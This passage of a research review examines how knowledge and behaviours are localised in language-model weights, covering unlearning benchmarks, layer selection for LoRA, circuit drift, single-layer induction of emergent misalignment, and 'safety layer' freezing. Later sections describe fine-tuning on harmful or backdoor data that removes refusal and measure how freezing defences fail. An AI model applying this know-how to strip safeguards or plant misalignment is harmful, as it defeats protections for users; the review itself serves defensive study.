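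The researchers first tested three attribution methods on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, with 10% to forget and 90% to retain. One method scored each value vector by multiplying its size by its activation. MemFlex selected vectors with a large gradient on the forget set that pointed in a different direction from the gradient on the retain set. WAGLE multiplied weights by their gradients and subtracted a penalty for interference with retained knowledge. For each method, they restricted unlearning to the top 10% of value vectors, then compared the result with unlearning on a random 10%.

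Forgetting and retention trade off, so comparing methods after a fixed amount of training can be misleading. Lee, Hwang and colleagues mixed the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5% to produce a series of models with progressively more forgetting. They plotted forgetting against retention and measured the area under the curve. They also compared forgetting at the point where general utility had fallen to 95% of its original level. Random selection had the best average on both measures in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct.

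Perhaps the attribution methods had simply missed the right place. To rule this out, the researchers planted the knowledge themselves:

1. They trained all the weights of a model on the retain set. This model is the ideal result of unlearning, since it has never seen the forget set.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They tried to unlearn the forget set by training the same 10%, and separately by training a different random 10%.

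The table shows the area under the curve for four unlearning methods; higher is better. WGA directly lowers the probability of the answers to be forgotten. NPO treats those answers as rejected responses, and DPO does the same while also training the model to prefer "I don't know". RMU pushes the model's internal states on forget-set text towards a random direction.

| Method | Llama, planted region | Llama, other region | OLMo, planted region | OLMo, other region |
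|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | .593 | .586 | .605 | .609 |
| NPO | .619 | .625 | .639 | .638 |
| DPO | .492 | .497 | .568 | .561 |
| RMU | .502 | .506 | .439 | .437 |

The planted region did better in four cases and worse in the other four. No difference was larger than 0.007, and every p-value was above 0.3. With five random seeds, high p-values can't prove that the regions are equally good, but any advantage for the planted region must be small on this measure.

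In another experiment, the researchers trained each region to match the MLP outputs of the ideal model from step 1. The other region could match them about as well as the planted one. The formula for the MLP output shows why. Suppose that learning the forget set changed the value vectors in the planted region $T$ by $\delta_i$. A different region $R$ in the same layer can cancel this with changes $\epsilon_j$ that satisfy

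$$\sum_{j \in R} k_j \epsilon_j = -\sum_{i \in T} k_i \delta_i.$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 value vectors per layer, so a random tenth contains more than 1,400 vectors that training can adjust. Training can combine these in many ways to produce the required sum on a limited set of prompts. This is the override explanation from fact editing, applied within a single layer.

But the cancellation depends on the values of $k$. On an input that activates the two regions differently, the changes might no longer cancel, and the forgotten answer could return. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' scores would not reliably show this, because they don't include a relearning test or a change of answer format. Their experiment is convincing evidence that a model can stop giving answers without changes to the weights that stored them, but weaker evidence that the location makes no difference to whether the knowledge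 is gone.

### LACUNA and the problem of circular tests

In an ordinary model, nobody knows where a fact is stored, so a localisation method can't be checked directly. Boglioni and colleagues point out that it is circular to test the method by seeing whether a second attribution method selects the same weights. This measures how well the two methods agree, and both could be wrong in the same way, for example by favouring components that are active for many different facts.

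LACUNA, released in July 2026, avoids the problem by fixing in advance which weights will store the new knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two decoder layers. When the model trained on text about a person, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. Training on ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups supplied people for the forget set and three for the retain set.

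A smaller region would have been a more precise target, but the models could not reliably memorise the details with 1% or 2% of the weights. The models' scores on general benchmarks also changed only slightly after masked training.

Boglioni and colleagues define precision as the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget region has a higher change score than one from outside it. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. They calculated several change scores for each method and reported the most favourable one. The scores were based, for example, on the size of the change or on whether it reversed what the model had learned.

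They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit is a relative of ROME and MEMIT that edits layers chosen from earlier causal tracing work. MemFlex uses gradients to find the modules to train, and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO, has no localisation step. None of them found the right weights. SimNPO had the highest precision of the three on email addresses in the smaller model, at 0.515. They also built an oracle, which used the true location and trained only those weights to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. Its precision was 0.915.

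The table shows how much of the forgotten information the smaller model still produced, as the percentage of answer tokens that were correct.

| Method | Email address | Phone number | Birth city | Driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 39.4 | 56.6 | 64.9 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Oracle | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The oracle was clearly best on email addresses, but not on phone numbers. Methods with almost no precision could still suppress most of the answers, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues also found.

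The unlearning methods differed in how much forgotten information returned after further fine-tuning. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's personal details, then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted it as leaked if it appeared even once. For email addresses, large parts of the forget set returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, less after SimNPO and least after the oracle. They conclude that precise unlearning is more robust. But SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

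The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully support it. The oracle differs from SimNPO in both its training objective and the weights it changes. A matched control would apply the oracle's objective to a random region of the same size, the kind of comparison Lee, Hwang and colleagues made. Precision also can't explain the differences among the three existing methods, which all had precision close to chance but leaked very different amounts.

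### Knowing the location and choosing the intervention

Even a correct localisation may not identify the best weights to train. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a LoRA adapter. Their localisation score distinguished facts stored in the two locations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981 (the same measure as LACUNA's precision). But unlearning a fact where it was stored worked better than unlearning it in the other location for only 17 of 36 facts.

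That number overstates the case against localisation, because training the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored. If about half the facts were stored in each place, as the pairing of facts in the experiment suggests, choosing the update by storage location could have been right only about half the time. The experiment therefore shows that training the adapter was better in general, which an engineer could have discovered by trying both kinds of update on a few facts.

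Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of choosing value vectors on a version of TOFU, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Random selection beat seven of the other nine methods, including MemFlex and WAGLE, under both NPO and SimNPO. Qian and colleagues' own method chooses weights by predicting how the planned update will affect the forget and retain sets. Its average beat random selection's by only .005 with NPO and .007 with SimNPO, and those figures combine separate evaluation runs.

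The selected weights also depended on the unlearning objective. When the method selected equally large sets of weights for NPO and SimNPO, the two sets shared only about a quarter of their members. A localisation method that uses only the stored fact would select the same weights for both objectives.

### Shared structure and damage to other knowledge

Unlearning may also work poorly because of entanglement, where the model uses the same representations or weights for the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep. Training even the correct weights would then damage both.

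Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by changing the model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six small language models on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to forget. In each decoder layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. For the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training, depending on the model, biology articles could change only the reserved weights, and a tenth of the other articles ran with those weights switched off. The longer a model trained this way, the further apart its internal states on biology and other articles were, by three measures of distance.

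The researchers then unlearned biology with WGA, RMU and WDR, which pushes the weights away from their starting values while training on retained text. They compared the models after the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With WGA and RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much on the retained subjects as the ordinarily trained model. With WDR, the ordinarily trained model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped. On medicine, chemistry and other subjects close to biology, the advantage remained about fourfold with WGA, but there was no clear pattern with RMU.

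None of the three methods had information about where the biology weights were, so separation reduced the damage without anyone targeting the right location. This doesn't prove that entanglement matters more than location, because the special training both separated biology from other subjects and concentrated it in the reserved weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have changed other properties of the models too. A direct comparison would run each unlearning method on the reserved weights and on random weights in all six models.

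### Why the experiments disagree

The results are more consistent for suppression than for removal. Intervening in any of many different regions can stop a model from answering a familiar prompt. Guo, Syed and colleagues found this with their original prompts, as did Lee, Hwang and colleagues with their planted region and Boglioni and colleagues with SimNPO. Targeting a particular location showed an advantage mainly when the researchers changed the question format or tried to restore the knowledge.

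The experiments also compared different kinds of regions. Guo, Syed and colleagues compared groups of layers with different roles, so their early lookup MLPs could affect every component that later used the information. In the other two experiments, both the true location and the rest of the weights were spread over nearly the whole depth of the network. Lee, Hwang and colleagues' planted and random regions were even in the same layers, where one can cancel the other before any later layer uses the result. Their finding is therefore little evidence that a late layer would work as well as an early one.

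Entanglement may explain another part of the disagreement. Lee, Hwang and colleagues first trained every weight on the retain set, so their planted region also contained knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, and restricting unlearning to that region could not protect it. LACUNA's training assigned the forget and retain groups to separate weights, so the oracle could not change the retain group's weights. Perfect localisation could therefore help more in LACUNA.

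For removing pretrained knowledge, the results favour training early lookup layers over layers chosen by output tracing. Training all the weights is also worth trying, since it was often nearly as good and requires no localisation. Only a relearning test or a new question format would show whether the choice of weights had made a difference.

Location matters more if the unwanted knowledge came from a fine-tune and the original weights are available to restore. In Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiment, copying the original weights back into the planted region would have recovered the ideal model exactly, while copying them into the other region would have changed nothing. But most fine-tunes mix wanted and unwanted learning in the same weights, so restoring a layer removes some of both.

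## Choosing which layers to train

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted knowledge, whereas a localisation made before any fine-tuning could help an engineer decide which layers to train. Training fewer layers means fewer new weights to store, and it may do less damage to the model's other abilities. It can also be faster, because the training signal runs backwards from the output and can stop at the lowest trained layer.

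A localisation is useful for choosing which layers to train only if training the layers it picks works better than training the same number of other layers. It also has to stay accurate as training changes the model. Three papers from 2026 give conflicting advice: one favours the middle layers, one the upper layers, and one a score that tends to pick the lowest layers.

### The layers that change most are not the best to train

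In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They used Mistral-7B and four OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because both families have public checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning without later preference training.

Their measures of change rose sharply near the output. In the largest OLMo-2, linear CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The average activation moved by less than 1 unit in most layers and by more than 12 at the end. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the norm of the update to the attention matrices rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last.

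Some of this is unsurprising, because the distances and weight norms are not measured relative to the original values, and activations grow much larger near the output. Billa's equalised-update control also showed that such a peak can depend on how the optimiser scales its steps.

Block swaps gave weak evidence for the middle layers instead. In the earlier OLMo-2 swaps, replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score very slightly, and replacing middle layers raised it very slightly. Zhao and colleagues saw the same trend across datasets and models, which is stronger evidence than any one of these tiny differences. They suggest that new information overwrites old information in the top layers but can combine with it in the middle ones.

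They tested this with Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, which puts LoRA matrices only in chosen middle layers. They divided each model into five equal segments and kept the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best middle choice | Segments trained, counted from the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
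| OLMo-2-7B | .28 | .375 | Second |
| OLMo-2-13B | .27 | .30 | Second to fourth |
| OLMo-2-32B | .29 | .32 | Second and third |

Training only the bottom segment gave .22 in the 13-billion-parameter model and .25 in the largest model. In the smallest model, training only the top segment gave .135, compared with .19 for training all layers.

The paper's abstract gives the largest gain over standard LoRA as 10.2%, but the scores in the first row differ by 9.5 points, which is still a large gain. The three-point gains in the other two rows are less convincing. Even on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, three points would be less than two standard errors if the two scores were independent. The best segments also differ between models, so each row compares the best of several choices with a single baseline. The 7-billion-parameter model outscored the 32-billion-parameter one, which suggests that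 something other than layer choice, perhaps the training settings, was limiting the scores.

Zhao and colleagues ran a finer test on ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, with the 13-billion-parameter model divided into ten segments. Accuracy rose from .450 in the lowest segment to .477 in the fifth, then fell to .382 in the highest. They recommend training the layers between 20% and 80% of the way up the model. Their figures better support a range of about 20% to 60%, since the seventh segment did no better than the first and the eighth did worse.

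They also checked for forgetting by measuring perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) on two sets of instruction prompts. Training the middle layers gave perplexities of 14.54 and 13.60, only about 1% better than the 14.70 and 13.76 from training all layers.

Choosing the layers that changed most would have meant training the top of the network, which was one of the worst choices in these tests. One likely reason is that few later layers can use an update made near the output. Such an update can change the wording of an answer more easily than the computation that produces it.

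### Scoring layers before training

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, propose choosing layers by experimenting on the frozen original model. The paper's subtitle mentions path patching, which measures the effect of one component on another along a particular route. The method that selects the layers is simpler. For each of about 30 inputs, it takes the model's most likely next token, which has probability $p$. It then sets one layer's attention output to zero, which changes the probability to $p^A_\ell$, and separately does the same to the MLP output, which gives $p^M_\ell$. The layer's score is the average total change:

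$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(|p - p^A_\ell| + |p - p^M_\ell|\right).$$

The engineer then attaches LoRA matrices to the highest-scoring layers. The score measures how much the original model relies on each layer, not how much training that layer would improve the model.

Zuo and colleagues compared this method with random layers and with two rules that need no measurement. The table shows perplexity on Chinese instruction data for a 36-layer model.

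| Layers trained | First layers | Last layers | Random | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 | 21.05 |
| 12 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 | 12.32 |
| 20 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.84 | 9.04 |
| 24 | 7.92 | 9.07 | 8.36 | 7.91 |
| 28 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 | 6.97 |
| 32 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.30 | 6.32 |
| 36 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Training the 12 layers chosen by the method gave 25% lower perplexity than training 12 random layers, 12% lower than training the first 12 and 18% lower than training the last 12. The 25% gap was the method's largest advantage over random choice. Training the first layers worked as well as the method with 4 or 24 layers, and better with 28 or 32. With 36 layers, every method selects the whole network, so none can have an advantage.

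The first-layers rule may do well because the scores rank early layers highly. When Zuo and colleagues analysed a 24-layer model after LoRA training, layers 0 to 2 were among the seven most important on all four datasets.

The table also gives a good reason to train all the layers. Perplexity fell with every increase in the number of layers trained, and training all 36 gave less than half the perplexity of training the best choice of 12.

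On commonsense questions, however, training about 30% of the layers beat training them all by 1.2 to 2.2 points in four small models. In two larger models, the scores were nearly equal. The comparisons did not include randomly chosen layers as a control, so they can't show that the choice of layers mattered. In Qwen2.5-3B, 1.65 points of the 1.9-point gain in average score came from one test, PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning. All-layer LoRA scored 60.6 on PIQA, but it scored 76.0 at a lower rank and 74.2 at a higher one, so the 60.6 looks like a bad run.

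Zuo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that does include random layers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on English instructions and varied how they chose the layers to train. Accuracy was 75.2% with layers chosen using the same kind of instructions, 73.5% with layers chosen using code, and 70.2% with random layers. Choosing layers by score therefore seems to help, but scores from the wrong task still gave about two-thirds of the gain over random layers. The scores may mostly reflect which layers are useful in general.

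### Advice that depends on the task

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, reached a different conclusion when they trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics. They started with a few layers at one end of the 32-layer network and gradually added more. AddSub is a set of simple arithmetic problems, and MMLU measures how much general knowledge the model kept.

| Layers trained | AddSub, from the bottom | MMLU, from the bottom | AddSub, from the top | MMLU, from the top |
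|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.29 | 43.95 | 3.29 | 43.95 |
| 2 | 3.29 | 40.37 | 13.42 | 43.85 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 41.45 | 14.68 | 43.68 |
| 6 | 11.14 | 41.71 | 17.22 | 43.88 |

Training the top layers improved the model's arithmetic more, with almost no loss of general knowledge. This result conflicts less with Zhao and colleagues' GSM8K results than it first appears to, because both experiments found the lowest layers a poor choice for mathematics, and this one didn't test the middle layers separately. The success of the first-layers rule on Chinese text is harder to reconcile with this result, but the models and tasks both differed, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

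Zhang and colleagues turned their finding into a training method that updates every layer but penalises large updates in some more than others:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \eta \sum_\ell c_\ell \|\Delta W_\ell\|^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\eta$ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and $c_\ell$ is meant to be a causal tracing score for general knowledge at layer $\ell$. To save compute, they replaced the scores with a fixed schedule. The penalty is strongest in the lowest third of the network, declines through the middle third and is weakest in the top third. The experiments therefore test a default rule suggested by tracing, not scores measured on the model itself.

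The rule raised GSM8K accuracy from 60.6% with ordinary LoRA to 65.3%. But none of the competing methods had a comparable penalty, so an equal penalty on every layer might have worked too. The evidence on forgetting is weaker, because the older Llama model used in that test started at only 29.8% on MMLU, not far above chance. After training on commonsense questions, it scored 28.3% with the penalty and 25.7% without it.

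The choice of layers sometimes makes little difference. In a 24-layer Qwen model, Zuo and colleagues trained the eight highest-scoring layers, first from the whole model and then from the upper half only. The restriction raised perplexity by 0.6% on code and 1.8% on English instructions, but made training 1.46 times as fast as all-layer LoRA, partly because they stored and reused the output of the frozen lower half. An engineer might reasonably choose the upper layers for speed alone. Otherwise, a short trial of a few layer groups, with all-layer training as a baseline, would be more reliable than any of the three recommendations.

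### Whether fine-tuning moves stored knowledge

If fine-tuning moves what a localisation found in the original model, that localisation could become wrong. Zhang and colleagues applied a version of causal tracing to Llama-2-7B and to versions of it fine-tuned on mathematics, code and commonsense questions. Their method adds noise to random tokens instead of the subject, and sums the rise in probability over every token of the correct answer. The lower layers had the largest effects in the original model, but the effects shifted towards higher layers after fine-tuning.

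In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that post-training barely changed which tokens and layers affected a model's judgement of whether a simple statement was true. While the model read a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France," they replaced its internal state at one token and layer with the state from a matching true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". They compared maps of these effects for the base Llama-3.1-8B model and two post-trained versions. Across seven datasets, the correlation between the base and post-trained maps ranged from .979 to .998. For facts taken from the fine-tuning data, it was .997 or higher.

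Those correlations probably overstate the agreement. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which hides smaller shifts. The maps also cover token positions, so if the same words matter in both models, the maps will correlate strongly even if the layers differ slightly. In some datasets, the value at one site changed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, a large general shift to higher layers would have been hard to miss.

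Zhang and colleagues' measure has a different weakness. They scaled each model's effects to show every layer's share of the total, so a layer's share can fall even when its effect stays the same. For example, if fine-tuning raises the upper layers' effect from 2 to 6 and leaves the lower layers' effect at 4, the lower layers' share falls from 67% to 40%.

The two results are compatible if existing facts stay in place while a newly learned skill relies more on later layers. Du and colleagues' other experiment fits this account. Patching states from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the opposite direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones. A map of the base model may well remain usable for an existing fact, though the shift in Qwen3's tracing peak after instruction tuning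 is a reason to check. There may be nothing to locate in advance if training has yet to create the behaviour.

### Localisations that go out of date

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Navigating by Old Maps*. For each task, they found the circuit, which is the set of connections between individual weight matrices (such as the query matrix of one attention head) that change the output most when disrupted. They then fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and measured the circuit again at regular intervals.

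The circuits changed throughout training, and connections in the attention parts changed more than those in the MLP parts. The attention connections also changed more in two skill tasks (completing a repeated pattern and reversing a list) than in two tasks about facts.

Some of this movement may be measurement error. When Chen and colleagues found a circuit twice in the same model, using different samples of the same data, the importance rankings of the attention connections correlated at only .66 and .59 for the two skill tasks, compared with .88 and .86 for the factual tasks. A measure that adds up absolute differences will count that noise as change, and the noise is greater in the tasks that seem to change most.

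Chen and colleagues located 800 components in the original Mistral model and trained only those. As a control, they trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, training either set beat training all the weights, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Without the control, the benefit of training fewer weights would have looked like a benefit of localisation.

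They suggest that localisation seems to work in unlearning because factual knowledge depends mostly on MLPs, whose circuits move less. When they made the model forget hazardous biology, its error rate on the forgotten material was .736 with located components and .716 with random ones. For the pattern-completion skill, the figures were .955 and .952. The gap was larger for the factual task, as they predicted, but the difference is small and comes from one task of each kind.

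Their best evidence that the circuit had changed during fine-tuning comes from a second experiment. They fine-tuned all the weights, located the circuit in the finished model, then used it to choose which components of the original model to train. This gave clearly better results on arithmetic, but it isn't a practical shortcut because it requires the full fine-tune that the engineer was trying to avoid. A brief trial run might show enough of the later circuit to be useful, and Chen and colleagues suggest using current gradients to predict it. Locating a larger circuit in the original model also worked better than choosing components at random. The larger circuit may have included components that would matter later, or 800 components may just have been too few.

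Zuo and colleagues' scores appear to change less with training. Their ranking of layers in the original model correlated at .63 to .89 with a ranking made after LoRA training, and five of the top seven layers were the same. But both rankings come from disrupting a layer's whole attention or MLP output, so a layer that the original model depended on would rank highly both times, even if the LoRA update to that layer did nothing. Whole layers may also stay important while the matrices inside them change roles.

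### Installing a behaviour in one layer

The narrowest choice is to train a single layer. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a 48-layer Qwen model by training a rank-1 LoRA adapter in just one layer. They have commented that layers 20 to 28 (44% to 60% of the way up the network) work best both for this kind of training and for steering.

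The two findings support each other less than they seem to. As with Wang and Veitch's edits, a rank-1 update to an MLP's output matrix, $\Delta W = ba^\top$, adds a steering vector $b$ with strength $a \cdot x$, where $x$ is the matrix's input at the current token. We should therefore expect steering and this kind of training to work best in similar places.

Results from training a single layer also don't show where an ordinary fine-tune puts the misalignment. Training that can change only one layer has to put the whole behaviour there or fail, whereas training that can change every layer can spread the behaviour across them. Suppose that misalignment requires a total score of 6, and that a one-unit change to the weights of each of three layers would add 1, 2 and 1 respectively. Any of the three could produce the whole behaviour alone, with changes of 6, 3 or 6 units. Gradient descent on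 all three changes each layer in proportion to its effect, by 1, 2 and 1 units, so they contribute 1, 4 and 1. An optimiser that took equal steps in every layer would change each by 1.5 units, so they would contribute 1.5, 3 and 1.5.

In this example, the easiest layer to train alone also contributes most to the full fine-tune, so success with one layer is some evidence about where to look. But the first layer could carry all of the behaviour when trained alone, and it supplies only a sixth or a quarter of it in the full fine-tune. Haseeb and Tahir's patching experiment found influential attention heads at a relative depth similar to that of the easiest layer, in layers 17 to 22 of a 36-layer Qwen, but it did not isolate the weight updates responsible.

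Swapping the weights of layers 20 to 28 between the original model and a full fine-tune, in both directions, would show whether those layers carry the misalignment. If the fine-tuned model stayed misaligned with the original weights restored in those layers, they would be the wrong place to repair it, even if an engineer could easily have introduced the misalignment there.

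## Freezing and constraining layers to protect a behaviour

An engineer who fine-tunes a chat model on customer data wants to add a skill without losing refusal, so she might find the layers that carry refusal and freeze them. This requires a more reliable localisation than repair, which only has to work once, on a finished model. Freezing has to preserve refusal while training changes the other layers, and some of the training data may reward complying with requests the model should refuse.

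### How to find "safety layers"

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, proposed the most direct version of this defence and tested it on four small chat models. Their method relies on the fact that every prompt ends with the same template text. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token is therefore identical for all prompts, and any later difference must come from what the layers have added. The method has two stages:

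1. Run 100 ordinary and 100 malicious questions through the model and save the state at the last token after every layer. For 500 random pairs of each kind, compare the angle between two ordinary questions with the angle between an ordinary and a malicious one. The layers where the two angles move apart give a rough range.
2. Multiply the weights in that range by a constant such as 1.2, and count how many of 721 harmless questions containing a dangerous-sounding verb the model now refuses. Adjust the upper boundary until the count peaks, then adjust the lower one.

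The second stage uses harmless questions because the models already refused most of the malicious ones, which left little room to tell one range from another. Unscaled Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 169 of the harmless questions. Scaling layers 9 to 14 raised this to 237, and extending the range down to layer 6 raised it to 297. Including layer 5 cut the count to 189, so the final band was layers 6 to 14.

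Li and colleagues attribute such falls to dilution, because adding an irrelevant layer reduces the safety layers' share of the scaled weights. Dilution seems too weak to explain this case, where adding one layer removed 108 of the 128 additional refusals. Scaling up layer 5 may instead have disturbed the input to all the layers above it. The boundary could then mark where scaling starts to disrupt the model rather than where the safety layers begin. Li and colleagues did find that scaling by a larger constant, 1.5, made Llama-3 write nonsense.

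The angle gap was absent in the base versions of three of the models, and the researchers concluded that safety training creates these layers. But the base models that Lee and colleagues probed already contained information that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Both findings can be true, because an angle between whole states may miss a difference confined to a few directions. Safety training may have enlarged an existing distinction.

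In both Llama models, the bands include layers 8 to 11. That block ranked first in Zong and colleagues' refusal transplants, though the evidence for the ranking was thin.

### Freezing the safety layers

The defence freezes the band and trains every other layer. The table shows the percentage of 520 malicious questions that each model answered after training on 1,000 ordinary instructions.

| Model | Safety layers | Before training | Nothing frozen | Safety layers frozen | Layers below frozen | Layers above frozen |
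|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 of 32 | 5.8 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6–14 of 32 | 1.4 | 10.6 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 13.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 of 18 | 3.3 | 18.3 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 35.1 |

Freezing the safety layers kept the rate below 10% in every model. It also worked when the models were fine-tuned on backdoor data, which contains no malicious requests but trains the model to open its answer agreeably whenever the instruction includes a trigger phrase. After that training, the models answered 48% to 81% of malicious questions with nothing frozen and 5% to 9% with the safety layers frozen. Their answers to held-out ordinary instructions were about equally close to the reference answers with or without freezing, so the freeze did not stop them from learning the task.

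The last two columns are the control. In Gemma, all three groups contain six layers, so they are matched for size. In the other models, the group above the band is about two to three times as large as the band, yet freezing that larger group protected much less. The advantage of the safety layers therefore doesn't come from freezing more of the network. Li and colleagues ran this control on ordinary data and data with uniformly agreeable answers, but not on backdoor data or data with harmful examples.

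Harmful examples weakened the defence. In a further experiment, the researchers added malicious examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and measured the same percentage in two of the models:

| Malicious examples added | Llama-2, nothing frozen | Llama-2, safety layers frozen | Phi-3, nothing frozen | Phi-3, safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26.0 | 7.9 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 90.7 | 23.3 |
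| 200 | 93.5 | 68.3 | 98.8 | 78.8 |

Freezing helped at every level, but with 200 malicious examples both models still answered more than two-thirds of the malicious questions.

### Freezing up to the transition depth

Lee and colleagues tested a harder case by training six models with LoRA on 100 requests and answers, all of them harmful. They then found each model's transition depth, the layer at which patching in the original model's state restores refusal. Finally, they repeated the training from each original model, freezing every layer up to that depth and training only the layers above.

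The depth of the transition was fairly reproducible. Across three training runs without a freeze, it fell at the same layer in Llama, Tulu, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen, and differed by one measured step in OLMo-2-7B and Yi. The true depths could differ by more than this, because the researchers measured only every third to fifth layer. In OLMo-2-7B and Yi, the frozen region would have stopped one or two layers short of the transition in some of these runs. In the other four models it would have covered the transition every time, so a freeze that was too small can't explain the results.

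The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts and the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated unsafe, as ranges over three runs. The last column comes from a control that froze the same number of layers at the top of the network.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusal before training | Refusal with freeze | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe with freeze | Unsafe, top frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
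| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

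Explicit refusal disappeared in all six models, even in Yi, where the freeze covered five-sixths of the network. But the freeze did lower the unsafe rate in every model, and the control produced little of this effect except in Qwen.

The two measures differ because some answers are harmless but aren't refusals. These made up 7% of answers with nothing frozen and 30% with the freeze. For example, when asked to teach people how to bully others online, Llama with the freeze replied that it's best to be respectful and kind. Two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning, and only one of the 535 was broken text. The freeze would therefore have some benefit for an engineer who cares mainly about harmful content, though about nine in ten of Llama's answers were still unsafe.

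LoRA did not cause the failure. When Lee and colleagues instead trained all of Llama's unfrozen weights, refusal was again 0% to 1%, and the unsafe rate was 67% to 85% with the freeze and 96% to 98% without it.

### Why the two papers disagree

Lee and colleagues also froze the safety layers that Li and colleagues had published for their four models, then trained each model on 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 19%. In all four models, the effect of freezing the safety layers was indistinguishable from that of freezing a control band of the same width higher in the network. In the earlier experiments, the position of the frozen layers had mattered a great deal.

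The most important difference is the training data. Lee and colleagues describe the earlier evaluation as using backdoor or ordinary instruction data. That is true of its main experiments, but it also tested mixtures containing malicious examples, and the defence already weakened there. These mixtures allow a rough comparison at the same number of harmful examples. Phi-3 with its safety layers frozen answered 23% of malicious questions after training on 100 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. After training on 100 harmful examples alone, it refused at most 5% of harmful prompts, and Llama-Guard rated 78% to 97% of its answers unsafe. The training settings and scorers also differed, so dilution by ordinary examples may not explain the whole gap.

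A difference in what the training data reward would explain both sets of results. Ordinary data don't reward answering harmful requests, so any drop in refusals is a side effect of learning something else. If that side effect comes mostly from changes to a few middle layers, freezing them prevents it, and the training objective doesn't push the other layers to produce it. Harmful examples reward compliance directly, so as long as the model still refuses them, the training loss stays high and training keeps changing the layers that aren't frozen.

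The papers also assume different adversaries. Li and colleagues assume a company that lets customers fine-tune its model, filters out explicitly malicious data and doesn't tell customers which layers it has frozen. Lee and colleagues assume an adversary who knows which layers are frozen, but in the freezing experiment the adversary doesn't use this knowledge. The adversary trains on the same data as before and can't change the frozen layers, so a careless customer with the same 100 examples would get the same model.

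### Where the change moves

To see how refusal failed in the restricted models, Lee and colleagues measured the transition depth again after freezing progressively more of Llama:

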